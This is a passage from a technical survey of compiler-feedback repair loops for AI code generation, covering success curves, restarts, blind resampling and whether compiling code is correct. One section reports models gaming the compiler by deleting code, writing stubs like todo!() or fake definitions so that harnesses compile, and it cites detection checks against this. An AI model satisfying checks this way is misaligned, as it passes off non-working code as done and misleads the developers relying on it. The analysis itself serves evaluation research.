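Even if p stayed constant for each task, a set of tasks with different values of p would not follow the simple formula. In a hypothetical mix, half the tasks have p = 0.6, 30% have p = 0.1, and 20% have p = 0 because a necessary fact is missing. The average chance of success on the first attempt is 33%. The table compares this mix with a set of tasks that all have p = 0.33.

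| Attempts | Solved, mixed tasks | Solved, identical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 62% | 86% |
| 10 | 70% | 98% |
| 20 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| No limit | 80% | 100% |

The first three attempts solve most of the easy tasks. After that, the share of tasks solved rises slowly, as each round solves one in ten of the remaining hard tasks, and it never passes 80%. The fourth attempt succeeds on only 9% of the tasks still unsolved, compared with 33% for the first attempt. The rate falls because the remaining tasks are harder, not because the model has become worse at repair.

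Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when a model makes repeated independent attempts at tasks of varying difficulty, the share solved is always lower, from the second attempt on, than if every task had the same average chance of success. The share solved converges on the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving. They also analysed 10,000 independent answers per problem from Llama 3 8B on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model's answers were right 27% of the time on average, and 98% of the problems had at least one right answer. If the model had had the same 27% chance on every problem, 13 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%.

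That result also suggests that few tasks are strictly impossible. Many more have a tiny chance of success, which *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) treats as a practical barrier, separate from a true ceiling. The difference hardly matters in a ten-round loop, where a task with a one-in-a-million chance will almost certainly fail.

Tasks with success rates close to zero determine how the average failure rate falls at high numbers of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that when there are enough such tasks, the failure rate on each task can fall exponentially while the average over all tasks falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. If the average falls as 1/√n, for example, halving it takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes 16 times the original number.

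These results concern independent samples, so they describe blind resampling better than a repair loop. Errors in repair loops also differ in difficulty. In *COBOLAssist* (2026), which used compiler feedback to repair COBOL code, models were good at fixing wrong data types and undefined objects, for which the compiler gave a clear description and the exact line. The most common remaining errors were misused program structures, misused built-in functions and unfinished blocks, which often require changes to several lines. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 were less effective even after several rounds.

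### Measured curves

Kiecker and colleagues measured the curve for real repair loops. They ran five workflows, one in two versions, with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and allowed ten repair rounds after the first attempt. Two workflows wrote tests for existing code, two wrote new code and one translated code between languages. The table gives the increase in completed tasks relative to the previous round, averaged over the three models.

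| Workflow | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, plain chat loop | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Writing tests, CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Writing code, INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Writing code, OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
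| Writing code, OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Translating code, LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, and rounds after the fifth to seventh added little. Three rounds were too few for the plain chat loop, which gained more in its fourth round than in its third.

The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter differ mainly in whether the first prompt includes the tests. When it doesn't, the model gets information about them only from the feedback after its first failure, and the number of completed tasks then increases almost tenfold. Much of that increase comes from information that the first prompt left out. In later rounds, the two versions behave similarly.

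The workflow affected the shape of the curve more than the model did. On the translation task, Qwen started near 30% and Gemma near 85%, yet both levelled off at about the same point. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the feedback and surrounding software matters more for repair than the model does. They tested only three inexpensive models of broadly similar strength, so the study can't show that this holds for the strongest ones. They also did not repeat every run. They counted a task as complete when it passed that workflow's automatic checks, which often included tests as well as compilation, so their figures describe repair loops in general better than loops that use only a compiler.

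Harder tasks can need many more than three or four rounds. In Rust experiments by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, models that received feedback while writing code resolved most errors within the first ten restarts.

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, report a repair loop that converged in every case. They trained a version of Code Llama to rewrite compiled C programs so that functions compute arguments only when needed. The checker, Alive2, uses a logic solver to test whether the rewritten program behaves like the original. On a large test suite, 19 programs failed at first, 17 with only syntax errors and two with semantic errors as well. All 19 passed after two to nine rounds, and none went back and forth between errors.

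Successful repairs took 5.3 rounds on average, and most took four to six, so a limit of three would have cut off most of them. These figures don't fit a constant chance of success per round. An average of 5.3 rounds would imply a 19% chance, so three or four of the 19 programs should have passed after one round, but none did. The standard deviation would also have been 4.8 rounds, rather than the observed 2.1. A program with about three faults, which the model repairs one after another with a 55% chance per round, would fit both the average and the spread. The fit is rough and the sample is small, but it suggests that the staged model of Dantas and colleagues may describe some loops quite well.

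This result gives little reason to expect the same success elsewhere. Nearly all the errors were syntactic, and Singh and colleagues had trained the model on the format. The model could also always answer by returning the program unchanged, since that does the same as the original, but it has no such option when it must write a new program.

### Limits, fresh starts and the order of repairs

A repair loop needs a limit on rounds because a series of failures doesn't show whether the next attempt would succeed. In the invented task mix, 44% of the tasks still unsolved after three attempts are impossible, and the next attempt has a 9% chance of success, so one more success takes about 11 attempts on average. After ten failures, 66% are impossible and one more success takes about 29 attempts. A developer can set the limit where those attempts would cost more than a finished task is worth. Kiecker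 and colleagues recommend that researchers justify and report their limits, since the same method can appear better or worse depending on where it stops.

A loop can also stop when it no longer makes progress. RustAssistant, built by Deligiannis and colleagues, saves a copy of the project, then works on one error and any new errors its repairs cause as a group. If a round leaves the set of errors unchanged, or the group has included more than 100 different errors, the tool restores the saved copy and moves on to another error. With GPT-4, it repaired 74% of 182 broken versions of popular Rust projects.

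A repair loop can alternate between two errors. Comparing each round only with the one before can miss this, so the loop should compare its current state with all earlier ones. The number of errors is a poor measure of progress because a correct change to a function's return type may cause an error everywhere the program calls that function. DeepFix rejected any change that increased the number of errors.

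When repairs have stalled, the loop can discard the failed text and start again from the original task. This helps when the first attempt commits the model to an approach that it can't repair. Suppose half of first attempts do this, and that each attempt within a workable approach succeeds with probability 0.5. A single run of six attempts then produces valid output 49% of the time. With two separate runs of three attempts, the figure is 68%, because the second run may start with a workable approach even if the first didn't.

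Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested fresh starts on HumanEval with nine mostly small models, allowing six attempts per task in total. They first measured how quickly repairs became less effective and reported that most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. They then restarted each model at the point where its measured effectiveness had fallen by 50% or, in a second version, by 80%.

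| Model | Continued repair | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The other four models improved with both versions. Part of the measured "decay" must come from easy tasks dropping out of the task mix, and that part does not reflect the model's ability. Restarting leaves the same hard tasks, so Llama's gain of ten percentage points suggests that the failed attempts in the prompt were also an obstacle.

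The evidence is weaker for the stronger models, where a difference of one percentage point is only one or two tasks out of 164. Adnan and Kuhn also chose the restart points using the same tasks they tested them on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every task within about two attempts, so the benchmark can't show whether a model of that strength would benefit from restarting. Restarting also doesn't help when the model fails because it lacks a fact it needs.

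Dantas and colleagues propose restarting whenever the measured success rate falls below 0.3. That could work for a service that handles thousands of similar tasks, but on a single task, two or three failures are too few to estimate the true rate well.

The order of repairs matters most when one mistake causes many messages. After a missing brace, a parser may misread everything that follows, so it makes sense to fix the first error and recompile before acting on the rest. Generative compilation, which interrupts the model at its first fatal mistake, has a similar effect. When errors are independent, fixing them one at a time wastes rounds. Five undefined names need at least five rounds if the model sees one message at a time, but possibly only one if it sees them all. That may be why feedback on whole files did better over the first three restarts in the Rust experiments.

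For errors that survive several rounds, better information may help more than another attempt. *SafeTrans* (2025) describes a system that translates C into Rust and first has the model repair its code using ordinary compiler messages. Many of the most frequent errors remained common after this step. The system then added instructions and examples for each type of error, such as how to handle a value borrowed mutably more than once. With this guidance, the models resolved on average about 55% of the remaining type mismatches and 59% of the remaining errors in which a type lacked a required behaviour.

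## What the loop adds to a model working alone

The usual way to measure the value of a repair loop is to compare it with the same model answering once. By that measure, the gains are large. In their Rust experiments, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also ran all seven models without a compiler. Feedback on finished files cut the average share of outputs that did not compile from 65.9% to 20.7%, and the average share that passed their tests rose from 26.4% to 59.5%. These are the results for two of the strongest models and the smallest one:

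| Model and task | Compile errors, no feedback | Compile errors, feedback | Passed tests, no feedback | Passed tests, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | 51.8% | 7.5% | 32.0% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries | 51.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, translation | 46.1% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, changed libraries | 65.0% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 75.0% |
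| Qwen 3.5 9B, translation | 85.5% | 36.0% | 8.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, changed libraries | 90.0% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |

With feedback, the small Qwen model did about as well on the tests as Opus did without it. However, the loop made the average task take almost four times as long.

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tests a wider range of models on easier tasks. Sixteen models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters had to solve 699 problems in C. The problems came from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same problems in many programming languages. If a program didn't compile, the model received its code and the GCC compiler's error message and tried again, up to five attempts in total. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.3, the largest, went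 from 92.0% to 99.9%, which left one failure. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters only went from 32.9% to 38.2%.

The 79.4-point gain was for Qwen 3 with four billion parameters, which rose from 18.0% to 97.4%. Kjellberg and colleagues' conclusion that this model with a compiler can replace larger ones such as Llama 3.3 is doubtful. Without the loop, word overlap with the reference solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.066 for Qwen and 0.413 for Llama, so many of Qwen's answers probably contained no usable C program. Qwen's second attempts differed from its first by 338 lines on average, which is starting again rather than repairing. Even after the loop, its overlap was only 0.129.

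Kjellberg and colleagues hand-checked the programs that all 16 models wrote for three of the problems. With the repair loop, the number of correct programs rose from 12 to 16 out of 48, and the number of incorrect ones, including those that did not compile, fell from 26 to 14.

The gain can also be large for a strong model in a rare language. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) tested GPT-5 on Idris, a functional language with an unusually strict type system. GitHub has about 2,300 Idris projects, compared with more than 24 million in Python. GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 Python exercises at the first attempt, but only 22 of 56 in Idris. With compiler errors and failed tests as feedback, it solved 54 of the 56 within 20 rounds. On the hard exercises, it used most of the rounds to get the program to compile and needed few more to pass the tests.

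### Attempts, verdicts and messages

A loop gives the model more attempts, uses the checker's verdict to pick out a valid one, and shows the model its failed text with a diagnostic. Comparing a loop with a single attempt measures the combined effect of all three, so it can't show whether the diagnostic helped.

Retrying until the compiler accepts a program could produce a large gain even if the model never saw the error messages. Opus failed to compile 51.8% of its translations without feedback. If every translation were equally hard and every attempt independent, four blind attempts would leave 0.518^4, or about 7%, without a valid program. The real loop left 7.5%, with up to 20 attempts. For the small Qwen model on the changed libraries, eight blind attempts would leave 43%, the same as the loop left with up to 15. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so blind resampling would do worse than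 these estimates. Even so, the improvement over a single attempt is not evidence that the models used the compiler's messages.

None of these three studies includes blind resampling, in which the model tries again without feedback. That control would show whether feedback helps more than extra attempts alone. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compared no feedback with two kinds of feedback. Kjellberg and colleagues gave each model one attempt without the compiler and five with it. Li and Krishnamachari compared several kinds of feedback and documentation, but never asked GPT-5 to try again without feedback.

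*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing code with drawing fresh samples on the same budget. The gains from repair were modest and varied between models and benchmarks, and fresh samples often did just as well. In GPT-4's planning tests, resampling without feedback also matched repair with feedback on graph colouring, but not on Blocksworld.

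### Retries with and without the failed program

Verma ran the missing comparison on three small Qwen2.5-Coder models, using 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The first was blind resampling. In the second, a placebo, the model saw its failed program and was told only that it was incorrect. In the third, the model also saw real test output, with the failing input, the expected result and the actual one. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the model had to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

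| What the model received on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The original task only (blind resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to explain the failure | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

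With test feedback, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with no retries but 6.1 points lower than with blind resampling. Adding the test output to a bare failure notice made no measurable difference at any model size. Blind resampling used the fewest output tokens.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to a program it has just seen. After a failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Adding the model's correct solutions for two other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, so the longer prompt did not cause the loss.

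The C experiment, where the feedback came from a compiler, shows signs of the same behaviour. After three attempts, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters still had 15 programs that did not compile. Its fourth attempts changed 0.1 lines on average and fixed one program. Its fifth attempts changed practically nothing and fixed none.

Two further studies separate the content of feedback from its form. The earlier one, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on short Python tasks. It kept 290 cases in which the model had failed all eight previous attempts, and allowed four new attempts under each condition. In the placebo condition, the model received its failed code with general remarks about requirements. These remarks had the same layout and number of bullet points as real test failures, but contained nothing about the task.

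Models that saw only their failed code solved 8 of the 290 cases. They solved 11 with the placebo remarks and 26 with the real test failures, so the information in the feedback helped. But blind resampling also solved 26, so the test failures only made up for the harm done by showing the code. Repair did no better than blind resampling even though the choice of cases favored repair, since blind resampling had already failed eight times on every case. The advantage of real test failures over the placebo is also uncertain, because it reversed in a small separate sample of 60 cases.

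The later study, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested whether a model can use patterns learned from many earlier errors. On 40 difficult cases, the model solved 10 when prompts included such patterns and 12 when prompts had the same structure but no relevant content. İşcan also trained small add-ons to the model's weights on the error information. The trained model solved 8 cases, the same as the untrained one, while a version trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks solved 10. With 40 cases, none of these differences means much. The results don't support the idea that the error information was useful, but they can't rule out a modest benefit.

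Proponents of repair loops reasonably reply that the models were tiny by current standards and that the feedback came from tests. A failed test shows that the output was wrong but not why, whereas a compiler error usually names the broken rule and points to a line.

The penalty also shrinks as models improve. In Verma's table, the loss from seeing the failed program falls from about six or seven points in the two smaller models to two in the largest. He repeated the test with another family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the loss was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the tasks on the first attempt and 4.5 points for one that solved 61%. Across six configurations, the correlation between the first-attempt success rate and the size of the penalty was very strong, at 0.96. Verma's explanation is that all the models copy to a similar degree, but a better model's failed program is a better starting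 point. Anchoring would then harm a strong model less, but that doesn't mean the model uses the feedback.

### The same comparison with compiler messages

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, addressed part of the reply by using compiler errors and a larger model. They had two models prove mathematical statements in Lean. Qwen3.6, a general model with 27 billion parameters, ran with its reasoning mode off, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion, was trained specially for proofs. Li and Li chose problems that Qwen rarely solved and used the same failed proof for each problem in every condition. They varied what the model saw and drew four new attempts per condition.

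Keeping the failure fixed makes the comparison cleaner than it would be in an ordinary loop, where each condition soon leads to different failures. The table shows how many problems the models solved in at least one of the four attempts. In every row except the first, the model was also told that an earlier attempt had failed.

| What the model received besides the problem | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
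|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the correct error message | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and a similar message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The correct error message without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| A similar message from another problem, without the proof | 47 | 32 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

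Showing each model its own failed proof more than halved the number of problems it solved. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its own failed proof exactly in 60.8% of attempts. Showing a model a failed proof it had not written did little or no harm, and the models copied these proofs far less.

The correct message undid nearly all the damage for Qwen. It worked much better than a message of similar type and length from another problem, so Qwen was using the content. But Qwen solved 40 problems with the correct message, no better than the 45 it solved when simply asked to try again. When the failed proof was not shown, correct messages were no better than wrong ones.

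The error message helped Qwen most on 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version that the current compiler rejects. Given only the failed proof, Qwen tended to continue in the old syntax and solved 8 of these problems. When it also received the error message, which indicated that the proof was written for the wrong version, it solved 25. On the other 117 problems, adding the message raised the number solved only from 10 to 15, which could be due to chance.

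DeepSeek-Prover got no such benefit, possibly because Lean's error messages for unknown names don't include the new names. The model was trained on an older version of Lean's mathematical library, and in 93% of the cases where it used an unknown name, the name had been valid in that version but had since changed.

Repair did no better than blind resampling even in longer loops. Li and Li gave each model ten runs at each of 11 problems, with up to 64 attempts per run. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it kept its failed proofs and their error messages, and in 62.8% with blind resampling. With so few problems, that difference could be chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with resampling, a difference that chance could not explain. Giving both methods the same limit on attempts favoured repair, because a repair prompt contained about 9,000 tokens or more,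 while a fresh prompt contained fewer than 150.

These results suggest that repair isn't always the best use of the budget, even when the compiler's message is accurate. They don't settle the question for ordinary programming. The problems were very hard and the proofs short, and Lean experts would consider a raw list of failures a crude way to use the compiler. Li and Li point to a 2026 proof system by Requena and colleagues in which repair needed fewer samples and cost less than repeated fresh attempts. That system used frontier models, let them search the library, and managed what stayed in the prompt.

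*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) also tested compiler messages, in Rust, but did not compare repair with a fresh start. It used 81 compile failures from Qwen3-4B's translations of C code into Rust. In each case the model went back to the same point in the program and had one chance to repair it. The model succeeded 36 times with the compiler's message and 22 times when the software only made the failed continuation less likely, without any explanation. The text of the message therefore raised the success rate by 17.3 percentage points when the model had to keep the earlier part of the program.

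### Messages that tell the model something new

An error message from the checker can add little if the model already knows the rule it broke, because a second attempt will often avoid the mistake anyway. If the model doesn't know the rule, a second attempt is likely to repeat the mistake, and the checker may be the only source of the missing information.

In *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop*, Rossi and Prestwich (2026) tested this with PyOPL, a small language they wrote, which no model could have seen in training. It is based on an older language, OPL, and is used to describe optimisation problems such as staff schedules or delivery routes. Its compiler has over 170 kinds of error message, many of which include instructions for fixing the problem. For example, the message for a range declared in the data file includes an instruction to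 declare it in the model file with explicit bounds.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4-mini had up to five attempts at each of 80 hard problems. When it had neither a description of the language nor examples, and the compiler returned only the words "Syntax error", it solved 10.0% of the problems. Adding the line number made almost no difference, but adding the full explanation raised accuracy by 21.2 percentage points. All three versions had the same number of attempts and the same verdicts, so the gain must have come from the message, or from chance, since each version ran only once.

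Without any detailed messages, a written grammar raised accuracy by 27.5 points and a few worked examples raised it by 32.5. Removing one aid lowered accuracy less when the prompt still contained the others, so diagnostics and documentation can evidently replace each other to some extent. The Idris study fits this pattern. A reference manual raised the number of exercises solved from 22 to 34, while one round of feedback from failed tests raised it to 27, and five rounds raised it no further. Only the loop with compiler errors reached 54. It had more rounds than the others, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the error messages, but GPT-5 had gained nothing from four extra rounds without them.

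Compiler designers usually keep error messages short because people skim long ones. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested whether short messages also suit a coding agent. They used Shplait, a teaching language with almost no public code, and put a single type error into each of 60 programs. In one program, the call that should have returned a tree's height was missing, so the program subtracted a number from the tree itself.

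Shplait works out types by itself, so it may notice a conflict far from its cause. In 21 of the 60 programs, the line it reported was not the line with the mistake, and once it was 44 lines away. The agent received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the failed tests only, with type checking switched off
- the two types that conflicted, usually without a location
- the conflicting types and the place where the compiler noticed the conflict
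- all of this and the chain of expressions that led the compiler there

Over 2,400 trials with a 14-billion-parameter model, more detailed messages led on balance to more successful repairs, even though longer messages could have led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Type errors helped more than test failures alone. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that compilers could offer a short report for people and a long one for language models. They describe their results as preliminary, and the programs had only 54 to 113 lines and one error each.

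The C experiment also suggests that clear error messages help, because some types of error fell more than others. On the problems where the compiler helped most, undefined reference errors fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, but cases where the model wrote the program in another language, usually Python, fell by only 44%. GCC explicitly reports a missing main function, but when given a Python program it reports errors about individual symbols without identifying the language. Kjellberg and colleagues think this difference in clarity explains the result, although some kinds of error may just be easier to avoid on a second attempt.

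Stronger models still need facts they cannot infer. *Fixed or Deleted?*, a study from November 2026, tested coding agents on 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that broke a rule, running each five times. It measured how often the agents repaired the violation and checked that the project still built. When the agents also received external findings about the violations, the repair rate rose from 26% to 69% for Anthropic's Haiku model, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet and from 45% to 93% for Fable. Nearly all of the improvement came in cases where the code did not reveal the rule. Without the findings, Fable did no better than the cheaper Sonnet, which suggests that the missing information mattered more than the model's ability.

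The changed Rust libraries belong in the same category, because the models' knowledge of them was probably out of date. Of the errors that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues recorded on this task while the models were writing, 18.1% were calls with the wrong number of arguments. Rust's message for this error usually shows the function's current definition, which is the information the model lacks. The diagnostic probably accounts for much of the gain over a single attempt here, but nobody has run the blind resampling that would confirm it.

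### Long programs and the choice of what to keep

Blind resampling looks good on short functions partly because a fresh attempt takes little compute and has a fair chance of success. A fresh attempt at a long program takes much more compute and is unlikely to succeed. At the earlier rate of 99.9% valid lines, with independent errors, a 1,000-line program needs fewer than three fresh attempts on average, but a 10,000-line program needs about 22,000. The longer program would typically contain about ten invalid lines, and a repair loop can keep all the others. Resampling one file or function at a time would narrow the gap, but it also keeps most of the earlier work.

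Copying is an advantage when an agent fixes one type error in a large project, because it should leave the thousands of good lines alone, though the same habit keeps a small model stuck on a bad 20-line function. Whether copying helps depends on how much of the failed text is worth keeping. Verma's correlation suggests this, and so do the Lean results, where a much larger model still did worse when shown its failed proofs because the problems were so hard that most of those proofs were poor starting points.

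Whether the next prompt should include the failed attempt therefore depends on the task. Li and Li recommend discarding the failed proof, but in the chemistry experiment with CLAIRify, the model did far worse without its failed plans. Those plans, written in a language new to the model, were probably close to valid. Without them, the model had to write the whole plan again, using a list of errors in a text that was no longer in the prompt.

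## Whether code that compiles does what was asked

A repair loop stops when the compiler accepts the program, but the compiler can't judge whether the program does what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for a Rust function that returns the average of two numbers, and the model writes this:

```rust
fn average(a: f64, b: f64) -> f64 {   // f64: a number with decimals
    a + b / 2.0
}
```

The function compiles because every name exists and the types match. The compiler doesn't check whether a function named `average` computes an average. This one divides before it adds, so `average(4.0, 6.0)` returns 7 instead of 5.

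The compiler function C(c) takes only the code c as input, not the prompt x that contains the request. If two users ask for different things and receive the same program, the compiler returns the same result for both. A user who wanted the first number plus half of the second would be happy with this function. Even a better compiler can't check whether code does what was asked unless it also receives some form of the request, such as a specification.

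### What acceptance establishes

Acceptance still rules out a good deal, especially in Rust. Each check leaves room for a related mistake:

| What the Rust compiler establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The text follows the grammar | The operations are in the wrong order, as in `average` |
| Every name refers to something that exists | It is the wrong function or variable |
| Every operation gets values of a suitable type | Two values of the same type, such as a price and a weight, change places |
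| In safe Rust, no code uses memory after its release or releases it twice | The program never releases memory, or stops because an index is out of range |

Safe Rust is Rust outside blocks marked `unsafe`. Inside such a block, programmers can use raw pointers and call C libraries, but they are responsible for preventing memory errors that the compiler can't detect.

Attackers often exploit memory errors, so ruling them out improves security. But a program without memory errors can still show one customer another customer's orders, because the compiler does not check who is allowed to see which data.

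### How much compiling code fails its tests

With feedback on finished files, Claude Opus 4.8 left 7.5% of its Rust translations uncompilable and passed the tests on 61.0%. The other 31.5% compiled but failed, which is about a third of everything that compiled. The same calculation works for every model that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested:

| Model | Translation: share of compiling programs that failed | Changed libraries: share of compiling programs that failed |
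|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 37% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 35% | 12% |
| GLM 5.2 | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53% | 15% |

The difference between the columns probably comes from the tasks. In the small programs for changed libraries, much of the difficulty was calling a function correctly, which the compiler checks. A translation had to reproduce the behaviour of a whole C library, and types describe little of that behaviour.

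The loop hardly changed these shares. Without feedback, 48.2% of Opus's translations compiled and 32.0% passed their tests, so a third of the compiling programs failed then too. On average across all seven models, about 35% of compiling translations failed without feedback and 39% with it. The loop more than doubled the number of correct programs because it got many more of them to compile. Those programs passed their tests nearly as often as the ones that compiled without feedback.

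That also limits what further compiler feedback can achieve. If the 7.5% of Opus's translations that still didn't compile had compiled and passed at the same rate as the rest, its score would have risen from 61% to about 66%. Feedback during writing removed about two-thirds of those compile errors, and the score rose to 62.3%.

Test code can also run without checking everything it should. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), coding agents used compiler errors and test failures to correct their work until every test suite ran. Some of these suites left out conditions that the reference suites checked. On Java, the faults that the agents' suites detected overlapped by 60% to 71% with those that the reference suites detected. Models answering without an agent reached up to 91%. The fact that a suite runs is therefore weak evidence that it is good. These results don't show that the feedback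 caused the lower overlap, because agents differ from a single model call in many ways.

### When a repair also fixes the logic

Achamyeleh, Thomare and Al Faruque (2026), in *HELIOS*, are more optimistic about what compiler feedback does for correctness. Their system decompiles programs, reconstructing C code from machine code. A conventional decompiler, Ghidra, first produces rough C-like code. HELIOS gives this to a language model with a text description of the function's structure, including which block of instructions can follow which. If the model's code doesn't compile or link, the model gets the error messages and one chance to repair the code.

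These are the average results on programs for ordinary 64-bit PCs, made from the HumanEval problems:

| Model and method | Compiled | Linked into a program | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Ghidra's code only | 45.0% | 44.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HELIOS | 85.2% | 59.5% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HELIOS and one repair round | 94.9% | 71.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Ghidra's code only | 71.4% | 67.1% | 58.0% |
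| GPT-4.1 Mini, HELIOS | 89.6% | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HELIOS and one repair round | 96.5% | 82.3% | 55.9% |

The repair round raised functional correctness by 4.0 percentage points for Gemini and 5.6 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Achamyeleh and colleagues suggest that syntax and logic errors are connected, and that fixing a missing declaration or a wrong type often forces the model to revise the code around it.

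The figures don't require that explanation. A program that doesn't compile fails every test, so making it compile can raise the score even if the logic stays the same. Before the repair round, 83% of Gemini's linked programs passed their tests. The round raised the share of programs that linked by 12.2 points but the share that passed by only 4.0. If the first attempts were otherwise alike, only about a third of the newly linked programs were correct, and the rest still had faulty logic. For GPT-4.1 Mini, 75% of linked programs passed before the round, and by the same estimate 37% of the newly linked ones did.

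GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest on the tests when its prompt contained only Ghidra's code. The full system raised its compile rate by 25 points but lowered its test score by two, so choosing between the two methods by compile rate would have meant picking the one that produced fewer working programs. Achamyeleh and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the benchmark in training, which would inflate the score for the simple prompt. However, the simple prompt also did better on 32-bit PC, ARM and MIPS programs.

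Some compile errors come from faulty logic. In the logging function `fmt_msg`, copying the header fixed the borrow checker error and also made the priority test check the right text.

But other repairs would also have compiled. The model could have replaced the priority test with `let prio = false;`, and the function would then never mark any message as high priority.

### Satisfying only the compiler

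A model can remove a compiler error by deleting the code that causes it. It can also keep a function's name and types but replace its body with a stub, a placeholder that doesn't do the work. In Rust, the body can be just `todo!()`, which the compiler accepts whatever type the function should return. The program stops with an error message if it reaches that line.

The loop returns the first text that the compiler accepts, so even an occasional stub can matter. Suppose that in each round a model makes a genuine repair with probability g and writes a stub with probability s. With no limit on rounds, the share of tasks that end in a stub is s / (g + s). If g is 30% and s is 1%, that share is about 3%. If a harder error lowers g to 2%, the share rises to about 33%. Harder tasks therefore end in stubs more often, even though the model is no more likely to write one in any given round.

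Fuzzing feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a function to find crashes. A small program called a harness passes the inputs to the function. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that models tend to write fake or placeholder definitions to get a harness to compile. If the harness contains its own fake version of the target function, the fuzzer tests the fake instead of the real one. The harness still counts as a success if the only criterion is that it compiles.

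*HarnessLLM* (2026) deals with a similar problem in code for Kani, a verification tool for Rust, where models may invent types so that their code compiles. Both projects added a simple deterministic check on the syntax tree. One looks for a local function with the same name as the target. HarnessLLM's check looks for a type that the Rust project already defines, and if it finds a duplicate, HarnessLLM reports the error to the model and asks for code without new types. Such checks only work for tricks that someone has already noticed.

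Other automatic checks have the same weakness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving model-written code and found that optimising for a single automatic measure encourages gaming. Its examples include fixes that satisfied a code analyser but not human reviewers, and models that learned to write trivial code during reinforcement learning.

### The port of Bun

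The largest well-documented repair loop ran in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner had Claude port his program Bun from the language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and runs tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own model and product.

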